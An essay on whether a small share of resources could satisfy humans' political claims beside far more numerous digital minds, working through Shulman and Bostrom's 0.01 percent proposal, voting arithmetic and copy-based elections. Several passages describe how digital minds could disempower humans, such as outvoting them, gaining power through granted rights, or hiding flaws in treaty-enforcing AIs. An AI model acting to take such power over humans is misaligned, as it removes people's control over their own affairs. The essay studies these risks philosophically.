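# Human self-determination beside digital minds: political claims that a share of resources may not satisfy

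## What resources can satisfy, and the three claims in dispute

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware, such as an advanced AI or a working copy of a particular human brain. Philosophers disagree about whether such a mind could be conscious, but many think that some digital minds would have moral status. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) uses that term in the ordinary way: a being has moral status if it or its interests matter, at least to some degree, for its own sake. If digital minds with moral status came to outnumber humans and outperform them at most kinds of work, the two populations would need some way of dividing the world. One proposal gives the digital minds nearly all resources and leaves humans a small share (0.01 percent in the best-known version) that would still be many times all present wealth.

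One objection is that people want more from a settlement than wealth. They also want to govern themselves, have a say in the decisions they share with others, and live free from anyone's unchecked power. Whether a larger share of resources could give them any of this depends on what kind of claims these are and what it takes to meet them.

### From the utility monster to the super-beneficiary

The worry about division began as an argument against utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize total well-being. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a utility monster, a creature that gains enormously more from people's sacrifices than they lose. Utilitarianism seems to require that everyone sacrifice themselves to it. Nozick thought this was absurd, and he used the monster only as an objection to the theory.

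Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that engineers could build something like a utility monster, a being far better than any human at turning resources into its own well-being. They call it a super-beneficiary instead, because "monster" insults beings that may simply be able to live very good lives. They describe several ways such a being could arise. Designers could leave out the boredom and tolerance that wear down human pleasures. Fast hardware could fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year. Digital minds may also need less energy than humans. In the paper's example, the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. The same energy would then support 120 times as many months of life, which is a powerful reason to give it to the digital minds in a shortage.

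Non-utilitarians face the difficulty too. Suppose a state pays every resident an equal basic income, and digital minds qualify. They can copy themselves in minutes, so the payment falls until no human can live on it. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the state could avoid this only by favouring humans over minds of equal standing or by restricting how fast digital minds reproduce.

That example depends on numbers, however, and a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that the paper conflates super-beneficiaries with large populations. A super-beneficiary is by definition an individual with an unusual capacity to benefit, whereas a billion digital minds with ordinary capacities can outweigh humanity only collectively. The difference may not matter much for dividing resources, since either kind of population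 could have the stronger claim. It matters a good deal for politics, because under the usual rule a single super-beneficiary has one vote and a billion ordinary minds have a billion.

### Satiable and insatiable claims

The hope of a cheap settlement with such beings rests on the thought that human needs run out. A claim is resource-satiable if some finite quantity of resources meets it almost completely, so that more adds little. Housing is a fair example. Let *x* be the number of rooms a family has, and let the degree to which its claim to housing is met be

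*s*(*x*) = *x* / (*x* + 1).

The value is zero with no rooms, 50 percent of its maximum with one, 80 percent with four, 90 percent with nine and 99 percent with ninety-nine. Another ninety-nine rooms would add about half a percentage point. The exact formula is arbitrary, but it matters that the curve climbs steeply, flattens, and has a ceiling.

The idea of satiability comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, whose definition is stricter. *Sufficient Autonomy and Satiable Reasons* (Huseby, 2017) quotes his definition, which says that the demands of a satiable principle can be perfectly met, after which nothing could satisfy it to a higher degree. For example, someone who needs bus fare has that need fully met once they have enough money for a ticket, and more money does not meet it any further. The housing curve approaches its ceiling but never reaches it, so it counts as satiable only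 in the looser sense, which is the sense that matters for dividing up a universe.

Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, thinks human values are largely like this. His test is a choice between one galaxy for certain and a 1 percent chance of a hundred galaxies, where people would much prefer the certain galaxy. Someone who valued every galaxy equally would be indifferent, since both options come to one galaxy on average. On the curve above, with galaxies in place of rooms, the certain galaxy scores 50 percent and the gamble just under 1 percent.

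The test shows that each further galaxy is worth less than the one before, but not that there is a limit to what galaxies can be worth in total. For example, if *x* galaxies are worth the square root of *x*, the sure galaxy is worth 1 and the gamble 0.1. The sure galaxy is still preferred, even though the total value can grow without limit.

A second complication is that a person has many wants, and one insatiable want is enough to make the whole set insatiable. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes this point mainly about machines, but it also gives the example of a person who has all the oxygen they need and may still want to improve the world for as long as they see ways to do it. It is therefore safer to call particular claims satiable than to call people satiable.

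Some claims can never be fully satisfied. Edward (2022), in *Can Raz consistently suppose that fundamental moral principles are satiable?*, reports Raz's contrast between making people happy, a task that can be completed, and maximising pleasure, which has no end point. A demand for as much pleasure as possible, or for ever more options to choose from, would use up any share of resources set aside for humans.

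Political claims fit neither description. A vote, a jurisdiction or a veto can satisfy someone fully, but none of these is a quantity of resources. A bigger cell would not satisfy a prisoner who wants to be let out, but release would. Huseby makes a similar point about autonomy. Freedom from coercion seems satiable, because a person can presumably be entirely free of threats and constraints, whereas there is no natural limit to how many options a person could have.

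Huseby also distinguishes two ways a claim can be satiable, and political claims include both kinds. Either the good itself has a maximum, as freedom from coercion does, or the good has no maximum but the claim is only to enough of it, as with influence over a shared decision. A person can nearly always have more influence, up to dictatorship, but a claim to a fair hearing and a vote that counts can be satisfied with less.

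The difference between a means to an end and a constituent of that end helps explain why money cannot replace a vote. Page and Heyward (2017) use this distinction, which they also take from Raz, in *Compensating for Climate Change Loss and Damage*. For Inuit hunters, caribou are a means of nourishment, and other food can replace them if the herds decline. But in a 2005 petition, Inuit groups presented the hunt as part of their way of life, with its own skills and economy, and food from a shop does not replace that. Deciding one's own affairs is likewise a constituent of self-government, so no payment can substitute for it.

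A sceptic can reply that people want self-government only as a means to being governed well. If so, a perfect administrator could replace it, just as the shop replaces caribou as a source of food. The distinction between means and constituents does not settle this disagreement about what people value.

A claim can be satiable even if no one is able to satisfy it. Edward discusses a lifeguard who can reach either three drowning swimmers or two others, but not all five. Raz holds that there is reason to save all five, and Edward concludes that a philosopher who allows such impossible demands must also be open to insatiable ones. This inference seems too quick, because five rescues would meet the demand completely, even though the lifeguard cannot carry them out. Similarly, a small people's claim to govern itself may be definite but out of reach because a stronger neighbour refuses.

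### Satisfying a claim and trading it away

People may still be free to trade a political claim for resources, even if resources cannot satisfy it. A claim is satisfied when its holder gets the thing claimed. The holder trades it away by accepting something else and giving up the claim. In an example that Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) uses for another purpose, a multi-millionaire sets out to buy every Roman coin that bears Julius Caesar's portrait. Most owners sell because they prefer the money, but a few refuse for sentimental reasons. The money does not satisfy the sellers' wish to own a coin. They give up one good for another, and may be right to do so.

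The same holds for a people that sells its independence. Even if the sale is voluntary and sensible, and leaves the sellers better off in their own judgment, they will no longer be independent. Some philosophers hold that certain political rights are inalienable, so that not even their holders may sell them, but that is a separate claim that needs its own argument.

Consent also matters, because selling something willingly differs from having it taken and being paid afterwards. *Theories of compensation* (Goodin, 2010) warns against assuming that a society may do anything to people as long as it compensates them for their losses. A society may close a filthy restaurant without paying the owner, and it may take land for public use only if it pays, but it may not do some things at any price. A person can therefore have a right that they may sell but that nobody may take from them, even with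 compensation.

Compensation may replace lost means, so that people can pursue the same ends as before, or it may help them pursue different ends that leave them as well off overall. *The Irreplaceability of Place*, an article on the homelands of small island states, argues that both forms fail when a people loses its homeland, and that offering different ends can add to the harm. Money for lost self-rule would be the second form. Even if the sum were generous, the recipients might not regard it as an answer to what they had asked for.

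Satiability means that extra resources may not be enough to compensate people who already have plenty for giving up political claims. The earlier housing curve shows this if we assume that self-government is worth a fixed 0.2 to every family, added to the value of its rooms. A family with one room stands at 0.5 for housing. Two more rooms would raise that to 0.75, a gain of 0.25, so the family would do well to trade self-government for them. A family with four rooms values self-government equally but already stands at 0.8 for housing. Because the ceiling is 1, extra rooms would always add slightly less than 0.2, so no number of them would be enough.

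So the ceiling on the value of wealth that makes a small allotment look sufficient for humans also makes their political claims hard to buy with a larger one. If the value of wealth follows the square-root curve instead, some sum would always be enough, although it may be very large.

### Self-determination, political voice and domination

Collective self-determination is a people's control over its own political affairs. International lawyers call it internal when a people runs its affairs within a larger state, for example through its own parliament, schools or courts. They call it external when the people can also choose its status, whether to be independent, associate with another state or join one. The claim belongs to the group, and a people can govern itself while most of its members have no say, as under a native king.

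People have a political voice when they have a real chance to influence decisions that bind or affect them. Being consulted is not enough, since a government can hear everyone out and still do what it always intended.

Domination means being subject to another's power to interfere at will, even if the other never uses that power. The standard example is a slave whose master is kind.

People can have ample resources without having the final say over their own decisions. For example, a family might have a large house and more money than it can spend, while an old deed lets a neighbour overrule any decision it makes, from the choice of school to what it has for supper. Ten times the money would not change the deed. Another family with a leaking roof but no such deed against it has the final say that the rich family lacks.

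Suppose the neighbour is good-natured and has not invoked the deed in twenty years. The rich family runs its own house, so it has self-government in practice. But it is still dominated, because it runs the house only with the neighbour's permission, and a quarrel or a new owner next door could end the arrangement overnight.

If the family had no deed and the whole street voted on every household's affairs, with one vote for each resident, the family would have a voice. Its votes would sometimes decide the matter when opinion on the street was evenly divided. But the family would not govern its own house, because the street would decide what it eats. If instead a court protected the family's control of everything inside its fence, while the street decided without it about the road, the water main and the dam on the hill above, the family would govern itself but have no voice in whether it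 gets flooded.

Freedom from domination is harder to separate from the other two claims. A fixed code could set the family's mealtimes, with an honest judge to apply it and nobody able to change it at will. The family would no longer be subject to a neighbour's whim, but it still wouldn't govern itself or have a say. Some philosophers would deny that it is free even then, including Philip Pettit, whose theory of freedom requires that people share control over the rules they live under.

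Humans beside digital minds could end up in the rich family's position, wealthy by any standard they now use but few in number and weak compared with everyone else. Shulman and Bostrom observe that ordinary democratic principles would give a vast digital majority control of transfer payments and property law, and therefore of the allotment itself. They add that a society with access to resources in space could outgrow one without it until the smaller society was powerless in any conflict. The outcome of such a conflict depends on relative strength, which can decline even while the owner's share grows enormously in absolute terms.

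Humans who wanted to buy the political rights they lack could offer only their allotment, which is one part for every 9,999 that the digital minds already hold. That might be enough to buy control of a small territory, which the digital minds could give up without losing much. It is much less likely to buy a veto over decisions that affect everyone. And if nobody can make the digital minds keep the bargain, humans are no more secure than the family that depends on its neighbour's good nature.

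## Offering humans 0.01 percent of everything

The best-known proposal for sharing the world with digital minds comes from Shulman and Bostrom, who compare three policies. Policy A gives all resources to humans. Policy B gives them all to super-beneficiaries. Policy C gives super-beneficiaries 99.99 percent and humans 0.01 percent. A total utilitarian prefers B but finds C about 99.99 percent as good, since well-being falls only in proportion to the resources lost. An ordinary human prefers A, but Shulman and Bostrom estimate that they may find C more than 90 percent as good.

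Suppose there are three possible outcomes. Humans get all resources (A), digital minds get all of them (B), or humans get 0.01 percent and digital minds get the rest (C). If A and B are equally likely, the gamble between them is worth about 50 percent of A to humans, because B is worth nothing to them, whereas C is worth 90 percent of A. For a utilitarian, the gamble is worth about 50 percent of B, and C is worth 99.99 percent. Both sides should therefore accept C while the outcome is still open. Shulman and Bostrom add that someone unsure which moral view is right could choose C as a hedge, and a cynic could choose it as realpolitik.

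### How a tiny share could be nearly enough

Suppose that digital minds raise world output 10⁸-fold, or a hundred million times. Physics allows far more than that, since the Sun gives off about twenty trillion times the energy that humanity now uses. The human share under C would then be

10⁸ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁴

times today's world output. Output is now roughly $14,000 a year for each person alive. If the population stayed the same and people divided the allotment equally, each would have about $140 million a year. Under policy A each would have $1.4 trillion. The 90 percent estimate amounts to a claim that the larger income would be at most about a ninth better than the smaller one.

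*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that the paper never explains how it gets from great wealth to 90 percent. The post suggests that the reasoning is presumably that extra wealth matters less and less to people who already have plenty. But that doesn't establish the figure, which also depends on how fast the value of extra wealth falls.

If we replace rooms in the previous section's housing curve with *R*, what humans receive as a multiple of today's world output, the curve is *s*(*R*) = *R* / (*R* + 1), and policy C is 99.99 percent as good as A. Even if people needed about 1,100 times today's world output to get halfway to full satisfaction, C would still be 90 percent as good. But if the value of wealth is logarithmic, each tenfold increase adds the same amount. C is then four tenfold increases above today's output and A is eight,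 so C is half as good. On the square-root curve, C is 1 percent as good.

Only the curves with a ceiling give 90 percent. The post notes that Bostrom himself, in the earlier paper *Astronomical Waste*, thought the future might offer humans new, resource-intensive ways to reach very high levels of well-being, in which case the ceiling may be very high.

Bostrom and Shulman later proposed several minimum levels for the human share, and thought the case for each higher level was weaker. A modest version gives every person at least a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, which for eight billion people comes to 0.0008 percent, less than a tenth of the share under policy C. Under the highest, present-day humanity would control something like 10 percent, a thousand times as much as under C. Whether the difference matters depends on what people want the resources for.

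### Adding political control

So far the sum has counted only wealth. Let *V* be the value of an outcome from an ordinary human point of view, on a scale from 0 to 1:

*V* = *w* · *s*(*R*) + (1 − *w*) · *c*

Here *s*(*R*) is how far resources satisfy people. Political control, *c*, is 0 if the claims to self-determination, political voice and freedom from domination are all wholly unmet, and 1 if all three are fully met. The weight *w* is the part of human wants that resources can satisfy.

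If *c* is 0, the second term disappears and *V* = *w* · *s*(*R*). Since *s*(*R*) is always less than 1, *V* is always less than *w*. For people who give resources a weight of 0.7, *V* stays below 0.7 no matter how many galaxies they receive.

Suppose policy A brings humans full control and policy C brings them none. A is then worth almost exactly 1, and C almost exactly *w*. For C to be at least 90 percent as good as A, *w* must be at least 0.9. The estimate therefore assumes that control makes up at most a tenth of what people want.

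The table gives the value of three divisions as a percentage of policy A, using the housing curve and the same 10⁸-fold growth.

| Weight on resources (*w*) | 0.01 percent of resources, no control | 10 percent of resources, no control | 0.01 percent of resources, half control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90 | 90 | 95 |
| 0.7 | 70 | 70 | 85 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 75 |

With a weight of 0.7, multiplying the allotment by a thousand adds only about 0.00007 to *V*. Raising control from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.03, more than 400 times as much.

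The formula is crude, and some of its assumptions count against policy C. Policy A might give most people no control, since a handful of humans could own everything and rule the rest. If A brought only half control, the 90 percent estimate would allow control to make up at most about 18 percent of what people want. If A brought full control and C brought half, the limit would be 20 percent. Other assumptions favour C. Because the formula adds the two terms, great wealth counts in full even for people with no control over their lives. Someone who thinks riches are worth little in captivity would multiply *s*(*R*) by *c* instead, which would make C worth nothing without control.

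### Stability is a different problem from control

Shulman and Bostrom do not claim that shares settle the matter. They think it is fairly easy to describe a future in which humans and digital minds both do well, but harder to find a stable arrangement in which neither side later tramples the other. The practical difficulty is that the institutions protecting humans would have to last indefinitely while digital minds outnumber and outpace humans. One suggestion is to create a large majority of digital minds that want to keep the arrangement. The moral difficulty is that a bargain that looks fair in advance may require measures that are hard to justify later, such as limits on how often digital minds may copy themselves.

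"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" defends protecting humans at some cost to others by pointing out that most people accept the cost of protecting the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. These groups differ greatly in political standing. Elderly and disabled people can vote. A white rhino may have guards and a reserve, but it has no say over either. The royal family is rich and secure, and by convention it stays out of politics.

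A stable arrangement could therefore leave humans with no control. For example, a trust fund might pay every human generously for a million years, under trustees whom no human can question or replace. Such a fund would be a great achievement of institutional design, but *c* in the formula would still be 0.

The allotment might also be hard to defend to the digital minds. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, an interview about a world in which AI does nearly all the work, Shulman speaks of AIs as 99.9999 percent of the people in a society. Humans would then be one in a million, and equal shares would give them 0.0001 percent of resources. Policy C gives them a hundred times that. The digital minds could see this as aristocratic privilege, even if the share looks tiny to humans. Shulman also expects people to create AIs that demand legal and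 political equality, such as AIs that imitate a dead relative as closely as possible.

### Decisions that an allotment leaves open

An allotment fixes how much humans own. It leaves at least six kinds of decision to whoever holds political power.

Whoever writes the property law has to decide whether people may sell their part of the allotment. If they may, a few buyers could end up with most of it, and those buyers could be digital minds. A ban on sales would limit what humans can do with what they own. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* describes how sales might play out among humans alone. The post criticizes the epilogue of *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario it ranks among the best few percent of plausible futures. In the epilogue, the distribution of wealth before advanced AI turns into permanent property rights in space, and some people buy up others' galaxies. This leaves a permanent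 underclass, though one that is rich by the standards of 2026.

Whether humans could defend themselves depends on the ratio of their resources to the other side's. If they held 0.01 percent of resources and had no allies, they could hold out only if attacking took about 10,000 times as many resources as defending. With 10 percent, attacking would need to take nine times as many. Bostrom and Shulman think an immediate attack is less likely than a race to grow, after which the winner would need few resources to coerce others. They suggest that "treaty bots", AIs built to enforce treaties, might help. But the weaker party might miss a flaw the stronger one had hidden in the bot, and might be unable to build a good enough bot itself.

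The two populations would also share space and energy. The Earth catches about half a billionth of the Sun's light, so 0.01 percent of the Sun's output is over 200,000 times what falls on the planet. Digital minds could deliver all the power due to humans under policy C to collectors in a distant orbit, and still leave the Earth dark by building their own collectors between it and the Sun. Heat is also a problem, because machines on Earth that used 10,000 times as much energy as humanity does now would give off more heat than the planet absorbs from sunlight.

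A new weapon or a badly designed AI on one side of a border could destroy people on the other side, so each population has a reason to inspect its neighbour. Digital minds would have a further reason, since humans could create minds like theirs on a private computer and torture them. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can hold such minds. They imagine a digital inspector that searches a computer, reports any crimes and erases its memory of everything else. The rule would still let outsiders search computers in human homes, and a human government that had no part in making it would have to comply.

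Movement across the border will be hard to regulate when people can change what they are. A woman who moves her mind onto a computer may want to take her share of the allotment with her. If she makes a thousand copies of herself, each may claim it. Human parents may have a digital child and want it to live with them. Someone must decide who may enter, who may leave and who still counts as human after such a change.

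Finally, the value of the allotment depends on its terms, since 0.01 percent of matter differs from the same share of energy or income. Suppose a treaty grants humans a fixed amount, worth 0.01 percent of the total on the day of signing, and the digital economy then doubles every year. After ten years the human share is below 0.00001 percent. A treaty could instead grant a constant share of a growing total, but somebody would have to measure the total every year, settle disputes about it and decide whether anyone may amend the agreement.

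If humans had authority over their own territory, they could settle some of these matters alone, but not the path of the Sun's light or the rules for experiments that endanger everyone.

### An argument that no allotment could be enough

The case against a settlement made only of resources can be set out in steps:

1. A claim is resource-satiable only if some finite quantity of resources would, by itself, meet it almost completely.
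2. Humans could hold any finite quantity of resources while others run their political affairs, shut them out of shared decisions and can interfere with them at will.
3. If people can hold a quantity of resources while one of their claims goes wholly unmet, that quantity does not by itself meet the claim.
4. So the claims to self-determination, political voice and freedom from domination are not resource-satiable. (From 1, 2 and 3.)
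5. People want at least some of these things for their own sake.
6. So a division that gives humans only resources leaves some of what they want unmet, however large the allotment. (From 4 and 5.)

Premise 1 defines a term, but a critic can object to the words "by itself". A family with ten rooms does not have its claim to housing met if an army can evict it tomorrow. If resources must satisfy a claim by themselves, then even the claim to housing is not resource-satiable, and the argument proves too much. A natural repair is to assume that people possess their resources securely. Secure possession of ten rooms meets the family's claim to housing but does not affect its claim to a vote. The repair works well for political voice and self-determination, but less well for domination, because people who possess something securely are already free, to that extent, from the power of others to take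 it.

Premise 2 is true of a group whose neighbour is much richer, but false of a group that holds all resources. Those include weapons, computers and land, so nobody else would have the means to rule the group. The premise should therefore cover only shares that leave the other side far stronger. Policy C is well within that range, since it gives the other side 9,999 times as much.

Premise 3 is that if a claim can go unmet even when people have a given quantity of resources, then having those resources does not in itself meet the claim. This is hard to deny, but it may seem irrelevant. Money is not the same thing as influence, yet rich people usually have a good deal of influence. Perhaps humans with a vast allotment could buy control.

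*By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* gives a reason to think this would become easier. Today it is hard to turn money into the best labour. Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion when he founded the rocket company Blue Origin in 2000, but SpaceX, which started two years later with much less money, has achieved far more. Once AI can do the work, an owner of capital could buy as much first-rate labour as their budget allows. Humans could then hire large numbers of digital lawyers, diplomats and soldiers.

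But the neighbour could hire them too. Suppose influence over a shared decision depends on what each side spends, so that humans who spend *h* against digital minds who spend *d* get a share of

*h* / (*h* + *d*).

If both sides spend everything they have on a political dispute, humans account for 0.01 percent of the spending. If digital minds spend only a hundredth of their wealth and humans spend all of theirs, the human share rises to about 1 percent. It reaches half only when digital minds care so little about the outcome that they spend one ten-thousandth of their wealth. The allotment might therefore be enough for humans to win control of a remote human town's government, but it would give them little influence in a dispute over the Sun.

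Another objection is that people may want control only as insurance, and not partly for its own sake, as premise 5 claims. On this view, a farmer who wants a vote so that nobody can take his land would be just as happy with a perfect guarantee of his title. The weight on resources, *w*, would then equal 1, and control would matter only through its effect on *p*, the chance that humans keep their allotment. The value of an outcome would be *p* · *s*(*R*).

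This reply is strong if the guarantee exists, but the premium may be very high. Bostrom and Shulman warn that if wars, revolutions and confiscations kept happening at their historical intervals, but on the timescale of digital minds, a person would have to survive an implausible number of them to reach old age. Suppose digital minds live through a thousand years in each calendar year, and the chance that someone seizes the human allotment is only 1 percent in each of their centuries. A human life of 80 years then spans 800 such centuries, and the chance of keeping the allotment throughout is

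0.99⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0003,

or about one in 3,000. People who want nothing except their property would still have an urgent reason to want power over whoever might take it. They might, however, accept a reliable court in place of a vote, which someone who values self-government for its own sake would not.

A third reply is that power depends on relative share. If so, humans could gain political control by holding a large fraction of all resources. With half, they could probably protect themselves and would have to be consulted. This is plausible, but it undermines the hope that a small share would satisfy them. The 0.01 percent offer works because people's appetite for wealth levels off at some absolute amount. If they need a certain fraction to be safe, growth does not help them, since 0.01 percent of a larger total is still 0.01 percent. Each gain in human security would take a proportionate share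 of resources from the digital minds, and policy C would no longer be nearly ideal for both sides.

Wanting security is different from wanting status, though both concern relative position. Some people simply want more than their rivals, and Forethought gives the example of someone who wants more galaxy-sized works of art than a competitor has. It would be reasonable to leave that wish unsatisfied, but it is harder to dismiss someone's wish to be strong enough that a neighbour cannot seize their home.

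### Trade between value systems

Several writers have reached similar divisions by starting instead from a disagreement about values. In an essay for Forethought, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine that most people want a familiar kind of utopia, while a smaller group wants to maximize total well-being. The majority could take the Milky Way, and the utilitarians could have all the other galaxies within reach. Each group would get something very close to its ideal future, because the majority cares about one place and the utilitarians care about quantity.

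*Stratified Utopia* works out an example with numbers. It contrasts mundane values, such as friendship, family and a good party, with exotic values such as maximizing the amount of pleasure in the universe. Mundane values mostly concern what is near us in space and time. Let *x* be the fraction of nearby resources that goes to the exotic side, and *y* the fraction of distant ones. The two sides value a division at

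mundane: 100(1 − *x*) + (1 − *y*)

exotic: *x* + 100*y*

Each side scores 50.5 if they split everything equally, but 100 if the mundane side takes everything nearby and the exotic side takes everything far away.

To add political control to this example, let *z* be the exotic side's share of control over decisions that bind both sides, and suppose each side values full control at 100. The mundane side then gains 100(1 − *z*) and the exotic side gains 100*z*. These always add up to 100, so whatever control one side gains, the other loses, and the two sides can't make the kind of swap that doubled their scores. They could trade if one side cared much less about some of the decisions. For instance, humans may care intensely about the sunlight that reaches the Earth, while digital minds spread over millions of galaxies hardly care about it. Trade can therefore divide authority by place or subject,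 but it does little to resolve disputes over decisions that both sides badly want to control.

Forethought's essay also describes how such trades can go wrong. Under majority rule, the larger group could ban things that it values little but a minority values highly. One side could threaten to create something the other abhors unless it hands over resources. The result also depends on how much power each side has and on what would happen without an agreement, and both can change. This gives humans a reason to bargain about control before digital minds become more powerful than they are.

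*Stratified Utopia* puts the chance of something like its own proposal at about 5 percent. This is the product of four probabilities, the lowest of which is a 30 percent chance that a division would last. Contracts might not bind beings who live billions of years later, and attack might be easier than defence.

The essay proposes firewalls that would stop information about the distant regions from reaching the human ones. They are meant as protection, because ordinary life might seem trivial to people who knew what was going on elsewhere, and because outsiders might otherwise interfere. People behind a firewall could govern their towns in every detail, but they could not ask for a say in the decisions of neighbours they had never heard of. Someone on the outside would also have to maintain the firewall, and the people inside would have no protection against whoever did.

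One alternative is to share control of the universe instead of dividing it. A commenter on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a post about bargains between countries such as the United States and China, warns that two separate camps in space could lead to war, threats and a wasteful race for resources. The commenter suggests a single joint superintelligence in which each country would have some influence. Under a similar arrangement with digital minds, humans would have some influence over everything but no territory of their own. If influence were proportional to resources, the human share would be 0.01 percent.

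Vladimir Nesov's *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* presents a similar division as a likely fate. He uses "permanent disempowerment" to mean that humanity survives, and may live very well, but never holds more than a tiny share of the reachable universe. He thinks this could happen if AIs cared about humanity even slightly. People would probably not let a civilization of intelligent octopuses die out if they could save it safely and with few resources, and superintelligent AIs might treat humans the same way.

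Nesov counts about four billion galaxies that a civilization starting from Earth could reach. Under policy C, humans would get some 400,000 of them. He objects that people could still use more. A limited amount of matter supports a limited amount of computation, so humans who wanted to grow into minds as powerful as the AIs in charge would eventually have to stop growing. Once the stars have burned out and resources run short everywhere, a small share would force people to live shorter lives or shrink their civilization.

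In terms of the formula, Nesov denies that *s*(*R*) levels off as early as policy C requires. A bigger share would fully resolve this complaint but would do nothing for someone whose complaint was about *c*. He says little against rule by superintelligence as such, and in a footnote he assumes that any humanity that survives will live under it, even if humans succeed in building AIs that share their interests. He argues that such rule need not be coercive, since people obey the laws of physics in every detail without being coerced by them. But unlike the laws of physics, a superintelligence that had decided to leave humans alone could change its mind, and people who depended on its restraint would be dominated in the sense defined earlier.

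One reader who commented on Nesov's essay came closer to the political objection. The reader discussed Jeff Bezos, who paid to raise the Apollo 11 rocket's engines from the ocean floor and gave them to the Smithsonian. The reader granted that the gift is worth something to the public, but added that the public did not get to choose it.

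## Elections in which digital minds outnumber humans

Giving every adult mind one vote may not answer the complaint that people never chose what someone richer gave them. In a democracy shared by humans and digital minds, a digital majority would control transfers and property law, as Shulman and Bostrom warn. A political party could then lawfully abolish the human allotment without a single human vote.

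Digital minds could outvote humans without wishing them any harm. *Can't Unbirth a Child*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, imagines trillions of AI people who earn their keep, pay for their living space and care about one another. They also care very strongly about making giant cheesecakes. They sue for legal rights and try to register to vote. If they succeeded, there would be a permanent majority for public spending on cheesecake.

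### Losing power by granting rights

Humans could hand over control through a series of well-meant reforms, without any AI seizing it. The risk depends largely on what digital minds want. Designers could make minds that are content to serve, own nothing and have no wish to vote. But people also have ordinary reasons to make minds that value their freedom. A faithful copy of a dead relative, for instance, would object to being switched off. Some customers may find the friendship of a contented servant hollow. People who move their own minds onto computers will keep their wish for independence.

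Once digital minds exist and ask for wages, many humans will think it wrong to refuse. Courts might extend existing protections to these minds before any legislature debates the matter. Businesses might want AIs to own property and sign contracts for the same practical reasons that led states to let corporations do so. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says there is a case for giving digital people the right to hold property, make contracts and sue humans for damages, since this could prevent massive injustices. It also warns that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power.

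A state could give digital minds some legal rights but not the vote, as it does with corporations. But digital minds who own firms and pay taxes could make the familiar argument that taxpayers deserve representation, and rights are harder to revoke than to grant.

Experts disagree about how much support such reforms would have. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, the median guesses were that 50 percent of citizens would favour basic protection from harm for digital minds and 30 percent would favour civil rights beyond that. Thirty percent is well short of a majority, but giving the vote to one group of digital minds can lead to giving it to more, because the first group can vote on whether to admit the next.

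Digital minds could vote against human interests even if they shared human values. An exact emulation of a kind and thoughtful person might vote with a clear conscience to cut the human share of resources, because the same energy could sustain many more digital lives.

### One person who becomes a million voters

Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Strange Intelligence*, pairs Nozick's utility monster with a "fission-fusion monster", a person who can divide and merge at will. The fission-fusion monster is a problem for theories of individual rights because they depend on persons being stable and countable.

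In *New in Draft*, an excerpt from the same paper, a wealthy "Robo-Elon" makes a million duplicates of himself just in time to register for the November elections. Each duplicate is a mature adult with as good a claim to citizenship as the original. An eighteen-year waiting period seems excessive for someone who is an adult on the first day, and a seven-year one, typical for immigrants, could still lead to chaos after a few elections. Even if the law allowed each person to divide only once a year, the population could double annually and grow a thousandfold in a decade. Schwitzgebel also considers designing AI persons so that reproduction takes them as much time and effort as it takes humans. They would then fit existing institutions, though they might find the restriction unnecessary.

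Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who duplicate themselves might have to share their one vote with the copies. Robo-Elon would then gain no votes by making a million duplicates. The argument is that rules humans would accept for themselves may also be acceptable for digital minds. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, states would probably limit births or require parents to post a bond. If people could duplicate themselves, constitutions would probably change so that elections did not go to whoever could afford the most clones.

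Vote-sharing works well for copies made the week before an election, but it is less fair to copies who have lived apart for years. Schwitzgebel describes Shriya, a scientist whose duplicate stays at home with their newborn child. After twenty years the two may disagree about most political questions, and neither would have an obvious reason to accept half a vote. The rule could also be used against a rival. A thief who stole the rival's mind file and ran a million copies of it would reduce the rival's vote to a millionth.

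The rule also requires distinguishing a copy from a child. Designers could make an exact duplicate, a duplicate with a few altered traits, or a new person who merely resembles the parent, and there is no sharp break between these cases. Someone who wanted votes could also make new minds with the right opinions instead of copying existing ones. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify one-person-one-vote or regulate the creation of such minds. They add that copies from illegal mass replication might have less political power than similar minds with a different origin, to reduce the incentive to create them.

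In *After Alignment*, RogerDearnaley and Herd discuss a stricter rule, under which AIs have no vote and uploaded humans have one vote per original person. The choice between such rules could affect the result more than any campaign. Suppose ten trillion digital minds are copies of one billion originals. Ten billion humans would outvote them ten to one if each family of copies shared a vote, but the digital minds would outvote humans a thousand to one if each had its own.

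### Ten billion humans among ten trillion digital voters

Suppose every mind has its own vote, and 10¹⁰ humans and 10¹³ digital minds vote on a yes-or-no question. All the humans vote yes. The humans decide the result only if the gap between digital yes votes and digital no votes is smaller than 10¹⁰.

If each digital mind votes by tossing a fair coin, the typical size of the margin is the standard deviation,

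√(10¹³) ≈ 3 × 10⁶.

If ten trillion digital minds each chose independently between two options, with even odds, their votes would mostly cancel out, typically leaving a margin of about three million. Ten billion humans voting as a bloc would be more than 3,000 times that margin, so they would almost certainly win every time, despite making up only a thousandth of the electorate.

Now suppose that digital minds lean towards no by 51 to 49. Their margin is

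0.02 × 10¹³ = 2 × 10¹¹,

which is twenty times the human bloc. Humans lose, and it makes no difference whether they vote at all. Even a lean of 50.05 to 49.95 would be enough to cancel every human vote.

Real digital voters would probably fall somewhere between coin tosses and a settled lean, and a lot would depend on how alike they were. Copies of the same mind who read the same news would tend to vote the same way. Suppose that digital minds come in families of *m* copies, that each family votes as one, and that different families vote independently. The typical margin is then

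√(*m* × 10¹³).

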